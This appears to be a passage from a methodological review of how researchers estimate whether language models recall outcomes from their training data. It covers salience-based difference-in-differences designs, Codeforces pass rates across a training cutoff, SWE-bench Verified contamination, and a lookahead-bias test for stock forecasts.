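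Large samples are needed because the estimate combines the sampling errors of four accuracy figures. With 200 votes in each of the four groups, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points, as large as the estimate. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size requires about 400 votes per group. For new models, there may be few suitable events. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, found that 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions whose sources came from after their cutoffs, but there were only three such questions for GPT-5.4. Lopez-Lira and colleagues object to the common practice of presenting a small sample like this as proof that recall didn't affect the main results.

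### Why the gap may change at the cutoff

For events after its training cutoff, a model lacks recent background as well as outcomes. Its training data may not include, for example, a small party's change of leader last month. This loss is probably greater for famous countries, because more recent text was written about them. The gap between famous and obscure items would then shrink at the cutoff even if the model had never recalled any results. A difference-in-differences estimate would count this shrinkage as recall, and so overstate how much the model recalls.

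One check is whether the gap keeps shrinking as events get further from the cutoff. Suppose the 7-point gap in the example is an average of 9 points in the first six months and 5 points in the next six. A straight line through the midpoints of the two periods puts the gap at 11 points at the cutoff, when the model's background knowledge was still up to date. Subtracting 11 instead of 7 reduces the estimate from 13 points to 9.

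Comparing only events just before and just after the cutoff has a similar purpose. Background knowledge should be almost the same for events a few weeks apart, so a sudden fall in the gap at the cutoff would suggest recall. However, the training text may include few reports of the last events before the cutoff, which would make the fall too small. Restricting the dates also leaves fewer events to compare.

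Putting the same recent facts in every prompt is another partial remedy. It reduces the difference in background knowledge without revealing the outcome, but it can't supply everything a model would have learned from hundreds of articles.

Other errors would make the estimate too low. If developers collected text after the stated cutoff, some supposedly unseen outcomes would be in the training data, and the gap of 7 points would include recall. To guard against a related problem, *WorldReasoner* (2026) excludes, for each model, any question that was already open before that model's cutoff, because the training text may contain clues to its resolution.

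The events may also differ between the two periods. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's success on topics from before and after its cutoff and found a difference of 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 8.5. The paper did not use this result to bound the effect of contamination, because the periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in the difficulty of the topics.

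The result can also depend on whether gaps are measured in percentage points or odds. After the cutoff, accuracy is 65% for famous votes and 58% for obscure ones, so the odds of a correct answer are about 1.3 times as high for famous votes. If accuracy on obscure votes before the cutoff is 60%, the same odds ratio also gives a gap of about 7 points, so the choice of scale makes no difference. If it were 95%, the ratio would give a gap of about 1 point. When accuracy is near 100%, researchers should therefore check the result on both scales.

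### The same items and models with different cutoffs

A stronger design puts the same questions to two models, one trained on reports of the outcomes and one whose training ended too early to include them. Because the questions are the same, differences in their difficulty or selection can't explain why one model has a steeper gradient.

However, the models will usually differ in ability, since newer ones tend to be better. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) tried to measure contamination by comparing models from before and after the release of various tests. For 9 of 11 tests in one dataset, no model was old enough to be clean. In a larger set of 69 models, the clean ones were few, old and weak, and the estimated effect on one mathematics test was positive or negative depending on how they weighted the questions.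 They got a stable estimate only when they used a test released in the middle of the models' range of cutoffs, so that the exposed and clean groups overlapped in ability.

A second set of events, from after both cutoffs, can correct for differences between the models. Suppose the older model's cutoff is June 2024 and the newer one's is June 2025. The table gives invented gaps between famous and obscure items, in percentage points.

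| Events | Newer model | Older model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Second half of 2025 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The newer model's gap is 1 point wider even when neither model has seen the outcomes, and subtracting that point leaves an estimate of 10 points from recall. But the newer model also trained on the background to the 2024 events, so this design controls for difficulty better than for background. It works best on events soon after the older model's cutoff.

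The recall estimate depends heavily on the comparison model. Zhang and Stadie used GPT-5 as the control for a Qwen model and found no significant sign of recall. When they substituted the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate rose to 0.055 on the Brier scale. They explain that a weak model doesn't show the normal benefit of recent knowledge, so the comparison counts that benefit as recall.

In another test, they compared GPT-5.5's answers about past events with forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known, so those forecasts could not rely on recall. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, which suggests that it had learned some outcomes, though only 60 questions fell on one side of that date.

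*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven models score the same company earnings calls from 2024. Two had cutoffs during that year, so their exposure to what followed the calls changed partway through. The other five models' exposure didn't change, so their scores showed how much drift there was for other reasons. Companies publish earnings calls on a regular schedule, so it is easier to find similar items on both sides of a cutoff than with wars or elections.

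### When other news crowds out a story

The designs so far correct for differences between famous and obscure items. Chance can also make one of two similar events more famous. In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting at length and ignored the storm. They had reported a similar Indian storm about a year earlier, when there was less other news.

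Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 to find out whether television coverage affected American disaster relief. Worse disasters get both more coverage and more aid, so they used two measures of competing news instead of simply comparing covered with uncovered disasters. The first was whether the disaster coincided with the Olympic Games, and the second was *news pressure*, the number of minutes that a typical evening broadcast gave to its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster.

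An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure reduced the chance of coverage by 4 percentage points and the chance of relief by 3. The Olympics reduced the chance of coverage by about 5 points and the chance of relief by about 6. Neither news pressure nor the Olympics was related to the number of people killed or affected, after adjustment for country, type of disaster, year and month. Competing news is therefore a plausible *instrument*, something that changes coverage and affects the outcome only through coverage.

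As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used this method on a language model. A researcher could compare a model's accuracy on events from busy and quiet news periods, then divide the difference in accuracy by the difference in exposure. If the Olympics reduced the number of articles by 30%, and each tenfold increase in articles raised accuracy by 8 points, the model's accuracy on events during the Games would be about 1.2 points lower.

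With accuracy near 50%, the researcher would need about 27,000 questions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Crowding-out may also be weaker online than on television, because a website has no half-hour limit. A practical study would probably need much larger shocks to coverage or many questions about each event, though several questions about the same event would add less information than the same number about separate events.

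To study recall, the competing news should also be timed to reduce reports of the outcome without affecting earlier coverage, for example by breaking on the day after a vote. The coverage must not change the answer to the question. Eisensee and Strömberg found that news coverage increased disaster relief, so researchers could ask about an earthquake's magnitude but not about whether the United States sent aid.

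Counting articles is also safer than using an event's share of the news. *Do media narratives shape foreign ownership?* (2024) notes that a major sporting event can displace other stories more than the story of interest, which raises that story's share of the remaining coverage.

Any estimate would apply only to events that editors cover on quiet days and drop on busy ones, not to events like a major war, which get covered regardless. Coverage of such borderline disasters raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points (standard error 25), but the average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points.

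The closest existing study of language models is *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025), which examined Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that one programmer assembled for training models. Its coverage was uneven, with almost 14% of the books coming from 2013 and 2014, so a book's publication year affected its chance of inclusion. The researchers therefore used publication year as an instrument for whether each of 12,916 books was in Books3, and asked six models to fill in missing names in passages from each book.

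Inclusion raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 2.3 for GPT-4o, each more than a fifth of the model's average score. The effect was smaller for most other models and absent for a small Llama model. It was larger for less popular books, perhaps because summaries and quotations elsewhere already cover the famous ones.

Publication year is a less convincing instrument than the Olympics, since a book from 2022 has also had less time to attract reviews and discussion. The results held up after adjustment for the number of reviews and ratings, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it. *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* objects that filling in names measures memory and reveals almost nothing about a model's general performance. That is a fair criticism of the study's claims about performance, but the results are more useful as evidence about recall because the task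 measures memory.

### Following passages through training

Researchers with access to a model's training record can use difference-in-differences without measuring fame. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) does this with saved copies of the Pythia models. The models' developers also published the order of the training text, so the researchers knew at which step the model trained on each group of passages.

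They measured the log-probability a model assigned to those passages just before that step and again at a later one. Because some of the improvement comes from the model getting better at language in general, they subtracted the improvement over the same period on validation passages, which the model never trained on. If a group's average log-probability rises by 12 and that of the validation passages rises by 10, memorization accounts for the remaining 2.

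This assumes that both groups would have improved equally without training on the passages (*parallel trends*) and that training on a passage has no effect before it happens (*no anticipation*). Both assumptions are easier to accept here than in a salience study because the training software shuffled the text at random, whereas editors choose which events to cover. Duplicates could violate the second assumption, so Lesci and colleagues used versions of the models trained on deduplicated text.

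The study sampled 14,300 training passages and 2,000 validation passages and scored them at 96 points in training. Larger models memorized more text and retained it longer, while the smallest, with 70 million parameters, retained nothing measurable. By the end of the first pass through the training text, the models had lost much of what they memorized early, and they retained the last passages best. The method estimates averages for groups of passages, and it measures how well a model predicts exact text, not whether it can answer a question about the content.

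The untrained passages may also benefit from training on similar text. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured this by repeating part of the training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents of similar type, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training text. They compared the resulting model with the developers' original, which had trained on the same text in the same order apart from the insertions.

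Among documents the model had not seen, a single exposure raised the average probability of each token by about 2.2% relative to the document's partner. But scientific papers the researchers never inserted also became about 4.3% more probable per token, presumably because the model had trained on similar papers. If the researchers had compared only the two models' predictions of the inserted papers, they would have mistaken much of this improvement for memorization of particular documents.

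The same kind of spillover could affect a salience study. A model may predict an obscure vote better, even if that vote had no coverage, because the training data covers many similar votes. Comparing the obscure vote with a famous one of the same type removes the benefit they share and leaves the effect of the extra coverage.

### Conditions for a credible study

A study that uses differences in salience to estimate recall should meet the following conditions:

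- The researcher starts from a complete list of events, including those with dull results, and chooses the questions without looking at the model's answers.
- Famous and obscure items match in type, period and region, and in how predictable the outcome seemed at the time.
- The measure of attention separates reports before the outcome from reports after it, leaves out anything published after the model's cutoff, and has a known reliability within the range of items in the study.
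- Some items are obscure enough that the model is unlikely to recall them. Otherwise, a flat gradient may only mean that it recalls everything.
- Every prompt contains the same kinds of background facts and requires a choice between the same answers, and the model has no access to search.
- The comparison group consists of events that the model could not have seen. The questions should have opened after the last date on which developers collected text, and each group needs hundreds of them.
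- The researcher tests the assumption of equal gaps where recall is impossible, for example by pretending that the cutoff fell six months later and checking that the estimate is close to zero.
- If a second model serves as a control, it is similar enough in ability to benefit equally from recent background.
- The results for surprising outcomes appear separately, since recall should help most with those.
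- At least one test of recall doesn't depend on fame. For company forecasts, *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers one based on the probabilities a model gives when asked directly about a past outcome.

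## Programming problems before and after a training cutoff

In March 2023, Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved all ten of a set of easy older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, but none of ten easy recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, examined this pattern with thousands of problems. They also counted each problem's mentions on GitHub, making their study an early attempt to combine a measure of salience with a training cutoff.

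### The problems and the count of mentions

Codeforces releases a few problems with each contest. Competitors submit programs, and the site runs them on test cases, each with an input and the expected output. Some test cases are public from the start, while others stay private until the contest ends. After that, anyone can read the tests and the competitors' solutions.

The researchers collected problems from 2010 to June 2023 and had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo write one program for each. They scored each program by the share of test cases it passed. Both models had a training cutoff of September 2021, and 6,738 of the problems came from before it and 1,378 from after.

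They also used Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles launched in 2001. The answer to each puzzle is usually a single number. People normally write a program to find it, but the researchers asked the models for the number itself. This sample had 765 puzzles from before the cutoff and 72 from after.

To measure salience, the researchers collected all public GitHub repositories that mentioned the website and counted matches for each problem's title or ID. One repository could contain many matches. The count doesn't distinguish a solution from a bare mention, and a title such as "Alarm Clock" could match unrelated text. They collected the data in the summer of 2023, so it includes almost two years of mentions that the models could not have trained on.

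They then fitted a regression for each period, which amounts to

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β ln(*D*) + γ ln(*M*),

where *p* is the chance of passing a test case, *D* is the problem's difficulty score and *M* is its number of mentions. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithms. However, its coefficients produce realistic pass rates only if difficulty is in natural logarithms, so mentions probably are too.

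### The gradient on each side of the cutoff

The table gives the Codeforces odds ratios for mentions, *e*^γ, with 95% intervals. An odds ratio of 1.045 means the odds of passing a test case rise by 4.5% when the logarithm of mentions rises by one. The last column shows the ratio before the cutoff divided by the ratio after it, a difference-in-differences estimate on the odds scale. Its intervals are calculated from the published ones, assuming the errors in the two periods are independent.

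| Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Before ÷ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) | 1.045 (1.03 to 1.06) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) | 1.011 (0.99 to 1.03) |

GPT-4 did better on frequently mentioned problems only when they came from before its cutoff, which is what recall would produce. The evidence for GPT-3.5 is much weaker, because its ratio after the cutoff is not significantly different from 1 or from its ratio before the cutoff. In slides for a 2024 conference talk, Roberts and colleagues concluded that contamination had occurred for GPT-4 and drew "no conclusion" for GPT-3.5.

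Even GPT-4's interval is probably too narrow. The regression treats every test case as a separate trial, although a correct program passes all of a problem's tests and a program that crashes fails them all. If each problem had 30 tests and their results had a correlation of 0.5, the true standard errors would be about four times the reported ones. GPT-4's gradient before the cutoff would still be significant, but the difference between the two periods would not. The actual number of tests varies by problem, so the result needs a reanalysis that groups tests by problem.

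The published version of the study, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (2024), added Google's Code Bison. Code Bison's odds ratio was 1.031 before an assumed cutoff of February 2023. Only 217 problems came after that date, too few for a useful comparison.

### A small gradient and a large fall

A tenfold rise in mentions raises the natural logarithm of the count by about 2.3. For GPT-4, this multiplies the odds of passing a test by 1.045^2.3, or about 1.11. GPT-4's overall pass rate before the cutoff was 37%. From there, a tenfold rise would bring it to about 39%, and a thousandfold rise only to 44%. A tenfold rise helped about as much as lowering a problem's difficulty score from 1,600 to 1,536.

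After the cutoff, however, GPT-4's pass rate was 16%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 27% to 13%. If recall caused most of these falls, GitHub mentions captured very little of that recall, possibly because Codeforces publishes competitors' solutions. A problem with few mentions on GitHub may have hundreds of solutions on Codeforces, and recall that helps equally with famous and obscure problems wouldn't make pass rates rise with GitHub mentions.

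Adjusting for difficulty may also hide some recall. More people solve easy problems, so the training text probably contains more solutions to them. Doubling the difficulty score multiplied GPT-4's odds of success by 0.18 before the cutoff and by 0.33 after it. Difficulty therefore mattered more when the model could have seen the solutions, which would make sense if it had mainly memorized solutions to easy problems.

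Roberts and colleagues emphasize that, even after the cutoff, the models did worse on problems that people found harder. They take this as a sign that the models' success did not come from memorization alone. That interpretation is reasonable for the full set of tests, but on the public tests alone, difficulty did not significantly predict either model's success after the cutoff.

The tests also changed. The median public input grew from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it. The researchers had to drop tests that Codeforces displayed only in shortened form, and 41% of the newer problems had no usable private tests, compared with 8% of the older ones. These differences could partly explain a fall in the pass rate.

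Dropping long tests also let slow programs pass. GPT-4's program got full marks on "Interesting Sections", a newer problem with a difficulty score of 2,800, by checking every stretch of a list one at a time. This would take far too long on a long list, and such problems are usually hard because they require a faster method. A high score here therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model recalled or worked out the intended solution.

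The published version reports no change in difficulty, based on a chi-squared statistic of 0.073. But the researchers calculated it from normalized counts, which ignores the sample size. If those counts were proportions adding up to one, the statistic for 1,378 newer problems should be about 100, above the significance threshold of 7.8. In their slides, the researchers acknowledge that the problems changed over time but argue that the effect on GPT-4 is large enough to make the conclusion robust. The regression adjusts for difficulty, so such a shift affects the raw pass rates more than the gradients.

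### Less time to gather mentions

When the researchers counted mentions, the newest problems had been public for only weeks and the oldest for 13 years. Among the older problems, the count therefore partly measures age. If problems from 2011 are simpler than problems from 2021 in ways the difficulty score doesn't measure, GPT-4 could do better on the most mentioned ones without recalling anything. The regression does not control for a problem's age within each period.

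The published intervals suggest that the logarithm of mentions varied about as much among the newer problems as among the older ones. This matters because a gradient would be hard to detect if the newer problems all had similar counts. With about a fifth as many problems, the interval after the cutoff should be at least 2.2 times as wide as the one before, and it is about 2.4 times as wide.

The counts may still not be comparable, since an old problem can accumulate mentions in textbooks and solution collections over the years, while mentions of a new one come mainly from the first competitors to attempt it. Counting only mentions from, say, the first three months after each problem's release would be fairer.

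### Puzzles no model solved

On Project Euler, GPT-4's odds ratio for mentions before the cutoff was 1.478, so a tenfold rise in mentions multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5. This gradient is far steeper than the one for Codeforces and close to what Shah and colleagues found when they asked GPT-4o for companies' revenues. Project Euler and the revenue questions both ask for a specific number that a model may have read but would often struggle to work out. GPT-3.5's ratio on Project Euler was 1.277 and not statistically significant.

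Neither model solved any of the puzzles from after the cutoff, so accuracy was zero at every level of mentions and there could be no gradient. The regression gave an odds ratio of 1.000 with an infinite interval. The puzzles may have been too hard to solve without running a program, so this result is not evidence that fame had stopped mattering.

The successes on older puzzles are better evidence. Many of the answers require more calculation than a model could plausibly do without a program, so when GPT-4 gives the right number immediately, it has probably recalled it. This argument doesn't depend on the newer puzzles, but it is weaker for the easiest of the older ones, which a model could solve by ordinary arithmetic.

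### Titles and tags

The researchers also tested memory more directly by giving the models a problem's ID and asking for its title. The models were no better at recalling the titles of problems mentioned often on GitHub, though they should have been if those mentions track exposure. For Codeforces titles, GPT-4's odds ratio was 1.010 before the cutoff (0.994 to 1.026) and 1.005 after it.

This result counts against the proxy, but the title test may be a poor measure of memory. For a problem with a difficulty score of 1,600 and 100 mentions, the fitted regressions imply that GPT-4 got about 28% of the title's words right if the problem was from before the cutoff and 26% if it was from after. A test of memory should show a larger drop for titles the model had not seen. The scores may instead reflect lucky guesses at common words, or some training on text from after the official cutoff, which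 OpenAI acknowledged for GPT-4.

Codeforces also labels problems with tags such as "graphs". More mentions made GPT-3.5 slightly worse at recalling the tags of older problems and had no significant effect on GPT-4. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people rarely copy the tags along with the problem, so a model may not see a problem's tags more often when the problem is mentioned more.

### Tests made from new problems

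Researchers who only want to know how well a model performs on unseen problems can leave out those released before its training cutoff. For *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems from three contest websites between May 2023 and May 2024 and recorded each one's release date. They compare models only on problems released after the models' cutoffs, and add new problems as contests take place.

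In LiveCodeBench, scores fell sharply on LeetCode problems published after August 2023 for DeepSeek, October 2023 for GPT-4o and January 2024 for Codestral. GPT-4o's fall came at its stated training cutoff and DeepSeek's at its release. Harder contests would tend to lower all the models' scores at the same time, so falls at different dates suggest contamination. However, LiveCodeBench doesn't measure how famous each problem is, so it can't show whether the models relied more on recall for famous problems.

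Comparing tasks from before and after a date can help separate recall from reasoning only if the date matches the model's training cutoff. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) compares 904 data science tasks from before June 2024 with 96 later ones. Pass rates fell by an average of only 3.5% across 16 models. GPT-5.4 dropped from 67.6% to 60.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 59.3% to 63.5%. But the training data of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 extended to July 2025, so newer models had probably seen material from both periods. The later set is also small, so each model's pass rate on it has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

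### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to change a project's code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. Developers used the benchmark's scores widely until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised them to stop.

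OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a model could fix the problem correctly using a function with a different name and still fail.

Such flaws also make recall easier to detect, because a model can pass only if it remembers the missing detail or guesses it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned `edit_only`, a parameter that wasn't in the task description, and roughly which version of the software introduced it.

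To look for contamination more broadly, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. These results are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how many points the models gained from it.

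OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found less contamination there. After a further audit, it estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Flawed tests complicate a comparison of famous and obscure tasks, because recall helps most where the task description leaves something out. If famous projects have more or fewer flawed tasks than obscure ones, that alone will change the gradient.

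### Popularity and newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the comparison of GitHub mentions across a cutoff on models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest later test, *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) asked two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 482 questions about 49 Java projects from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The models scored lower on questions posted after their cutoffs, and high scores often came from repeating the forum's answers verbatim. The researchers had ranked candidate projects by GitHub stars, a common measure of popularity.

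A project's popularity is only a rough proxy for exposure to a particular answer about it, so each forum question's view count would probably measure salience better in such a test. The larger dataset that the questions came from also excludes obscure projects, since its least popular project has 958 stars.

*The Recall Trap* (2026) instead uses stars to check whether memorization explains why changing how a model receives code affects its success on SWE-bench Verified. The change raised success by 9 percentage points on a project with about 4,000 stars and by 10 on one with about 60,000, and overall the benefit had almost no correlation with popularity. *The Recall Trap* acknowledges that all the projects are popular, so the model may have memorized code from all of them.

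Models can even be less accurate on more popular projects. *AgentLTL* (2026) tested two Qwen3.5 models and a Gemma 4 model on questions about code. They answered 52% of questions correctly for the least popular group of projects and 24% for the most popular. The paper attributes this to the size of well-known libraries, which makes the relevant code harder to find. The models could search the files, so this was not a closed-book test. A difference in difficulty this large could easily hide the effect of recall on accuracy.

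Comparing a model's code with the original requires no popularity measure. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had models build 186 software projects from scratch and counted how many of the 12-token sequences in their code also appeared in the original. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 showed the strongest signs of memorization. But even code that overlapped heavily with the original often failed the task, so a model can recall much of a solution without this showing in its score.

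## Company forecasts and recall of past outcomes

A researcher can ask a model what it remembers instead of measuring popularity. Economists often give a language model an old headline, ask whether the news is good or bad for a company's shares, and compare the answer with the next day's price. If the model trained on reports of that price, its answer may be partly recall. In the June 2026 version of *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Zhenyu Gao, Wenxi Jiang and Yutong Yan test for this by also asking the model about each price move without showing it the headline. Popularity may still affect the result of their test.

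### Asking for the outcome directly

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. Its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Gao and colleagues asked Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter Meta model with a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, whether Kodak's closing price on 29 July had gone up or down from the previous day. They gave the model only the company's name, its stock ticker and the date, and told it to answer "up", "down" or "unknown".

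The researchers then read off the probability that the model gave to each answer. They define the *Lookahead Propensity* (LAP) as

LAP = P(up) + P(down).

For Kodak, P(up) was about 0.9999, so LAP was almost exactly 1. LAP is near zero when a model would almost certainly answer "unknown".

LAP measures whether the model commits to a direction, even a wrong one, so a model that was certain Kodak had fallen would also have an LAP of 1. The researchers therefore checked whether P(up) − P(down) predicted the actual return, comparing companies on the same date and allowing each company its own average. In the half of the sample with higher LAP, a one-unit rise in this difference was associated with a return 0.31 percentage points higher. The relationship was not significant in the other half.

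So the model does recall something, but apparently not much. Going from a certain "down" to a certain "up" is a change of two units, worth about 0.6 points. Suppose that a company's shares typically move 2 points up or down relative to other companies' shares. A model that always remembered the direction would then show a gap of 4 points, and a gap of 0.6 implies that it is right only about 58% of the time. Average LAP in this half of the sample was 0.79, so the model often commits to a direction it doesn't really remember. (It may do better at recalling days when the whole market rose or fell, which a comparison within dates leaves out.)

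The query also can't separate a remembered outcome from a guess based on background knowledge. When asked about Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter of 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.97. Spending did rise, from 5.5% to 9.0% of assets. But a model could have guessed this if it remembered only that Amazon was expanding its warehouses and data centres during the pandemic.

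### How memory could enter a forecast

A model may remember an outcome without using it when it reads a headline. To test whether it does, Gao and colleagues split the outcome into μ, the best prediction anyone could have made from the news at the time, and ε, the surprise. They then write the model's forecast as

*F* = μ + γ × *L* × ε.

Here *L* is how much of the outcome the model has memorized, measured by LAP, and γ is how much of that memory enters the forecast. Suppose a well-informed reader would have expected Kodak's shares to rise 18%, but they rose 318%, a surprise of 300 percentage points. If *L* is 1 and γ is 0.1, the model forecasts a rise of 48%.

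The actual headline was "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients", and the model called it good news with a stated confidence of 1.0. A reader who didn't know what happened the next day would probably have said the same, since the headline reports that the shares had already tripled. Kodak is a good example of a high *L*, but it provides no evidence about γ.

To detect γ across many headlines, the researchers fit the regression

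*Y* = β₁*F* + β₂LAP + β₃(*F* × LAP) + error,

where *Y* is the actual outcome. If β₃ is positive, the forecast is a stronger predictor where LAP is high, which they interpret as a sign that memory has entered the forecast.

Their reasoning depends on how the slope of *Y* on *F* changes with LAP. Among cases with the same LAP, *a*, the slope is

(Var(μ) + γ*a*Var(ε)) / (Var(μ) + γ²*a*²Var(ε)).

The slope equals 1 when *a* is zero and at first rises with *a*. But Jingyu He (2026), in *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, pointed out that a model with perfect memory would forecast the exact outcome, so the slope would return to 1. An analysis of only cases with no memory or perfect memory would therefore find no interaction, even though half the forecasts might be pure recall.

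The June version rules out perfect memory and assumes that the slope doesn't fall as LAP rises. This would be a strong assumption for exact forecasts of daily returns, because surprises are far larger than anything that can be predicted from a headline. If Var(ε) is 1,000 times Var(μ), the slope peaks when γ*a* is only 0.03 and falls as γ*a* rises further.

The problem is less serious in practice because the headline study uses labels, coded as 1 for "good", 0 for "neutral" and −1 for "bad", rather than exact forecasts. A label can't reproduce the size of a price move, so better memory only makes the label match the move's direction more often, and the slope keeps rising. A positive interaction is therefore a reasonable sign of recall, as long as nothing else that strengthens the relationship also rises with LAP.

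### Headlines and capital spending

The main sample contains 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 American companies from 2012 to 2023. A second test uses 106,994 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, from 3,920 companies between 2006 and 2020. The model read the first 1,000 words of each transcript and predicted capital spending on a five-point scale from −1 to 1. The outcome was capital spending two quarters later, as a percentage of assets. The researchers repeated both tests on outcomes from 2024, after the model's cutoff.

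The table gives the effect of a one-unit rise in the model's signal, in percentage points. The last column shows how much a one-standard-deviation rise in LAP adds to this effect, with a 95% interval. The figures for 2024 and all the intervals in that column are calculated from the published coefficients, t-statistics and standard deviations.

| Outcome | Period | Cases | Effect of signal | Added per standard deviation of LAP |
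|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-day return | 2012–2023 | 91,357 | 0.21 | 0.067 (0.03 to 0.10) |
| Next-day return | 2024 | 7,568 | 0.44 | 0.058 (−0.05 to 0.16) |
| Capital spending | 2006–2020 | 106,994 | 0.55 | 0.065 (0.00 to 0.13) |
| Capital spending | 2024 | 6,744 | 0.23 | 0.091 (−0.04 to 0.22) |

Before the cutoff, a headline the model called good predicted a next-day return 0.21 points higher than one it called neutral. The effect rose from 0.14 points where LAP was 0 to 0.30 where LAP was 1. Average LAP was 0.41, so if this increase reflects only recall, recall accounts for about a third of the average effect. The increase was unchanged when the researchers adjusted for the probability the model gave to its chosen label, so LAP is not just another measure of the model's confidence.

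The result for capital spending is weaker. The interaction is barely significant, and LAP was below 0.2 in 96% of cases. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP adds 12% to the signal's effect, but such a case is unusual. At the average LAP of 0.028, the interaction adds about 0.014 points to an effect of 0.55, or less than 3%. Even if that addition is entirely due to recall, it makes little difference to the overall result.

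### Heavy coverage and large price moves

LAP may also be higher on days when a lot was happening. Average LAP for the headlines peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic brought heavy coverage and large price swings. When prices move more, a model will show a larger effect in percentage points even if its skill at reading headlines is the same.

This could account for the whole interaction. Ignoring the adjustments for company and date, the correlation between the model's labels and next-day returns is about 0.045. Suppose this correlation is the same at every level of LAP, but the standard deviation of returns is 2.9% where LAP is zero and 6.2% where it is 1. The effect of the signal would then be 0.14 points where LAP is zero and 0.30 where it is 1, which matches the published results without assuming any recall.

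The test assumes that the variance of the surprise doesn't depend on LAP. Kodak is an exception, because its surprise was very large, the press covered it for months, and the model recalls it with near certainty. Comparing companies on the same date doesn't solve this, because some companies' shares still move more than others'. A simple check would be to count how often the model's label matches the direction of the next day's move, because a larger move wouldn't raise that count by itself.

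Fame could also raise LAP without any recall of the outcome. Shah and colleagues found that models guess more readily about larger companies, and Llama 3.3 may do the same. Famous companies' headlines may also be easier to interpret, because the model has more information about their business.

He, who discussed the paper at a meeting of the Asian Bureau of Finance and Economic Research (ABFER) in May 2026, proposed removing the part of LAP that salience predicts. The researcher would first predict LAP from measures such as news volume, company size and earlier volatility, and then use only the difference:

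adjusted LAP = LAP − LAP predicted from salience.

If Kodak has an LAP of 1.0 and companies with similar coverage average 0.9, Kodak's adjusted value is 0.1. An obscure company with an LAP of 0.8, in a group that averages 0.2, has an adjusted value of 0.6. The researcher would then repeat the regression with the adjusted values.

If the interaction remained after this adjustment, it would be much better evidence of recall, but its disappearance would be hard to interpret. Heavy coverage is one of the main reasons that outcomes enter the training text, so removing the part of LAP that coverage predicts also removes real recall. The usual salience comparison relies on fame to create differences in exposure, whereas this adjustment uses only the differences in LAP that fame doesn't explain. Random error will make up more of the variation in those remaining differences.

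He also suggested comparing high-LAP and low-LAP cases that are similar in salience, and asking the recall question with the wrong date or the wrong company. For example, the researcher could measure the model's LAP for Kodak on another day in July 2020. If that value strengthened the forecast as much as the correct date's LAP did, the interaction would probably reflect general familiarity with Kodak or with the period. The two values may be closely related, so it would be best to include both in the same regression.

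The discussant is also concerned that the recall question and the headline question are different prompts. A model may recall an outcome when asked directly but not use it in a forecast. It may also answer "unknown" when given only a name and date, yet recall the outcome when the headline adds detail. Removing the company's name from each headline and comparing the two forecasts would test more directly whether memory changes the answer.

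### What the 2024 results can show

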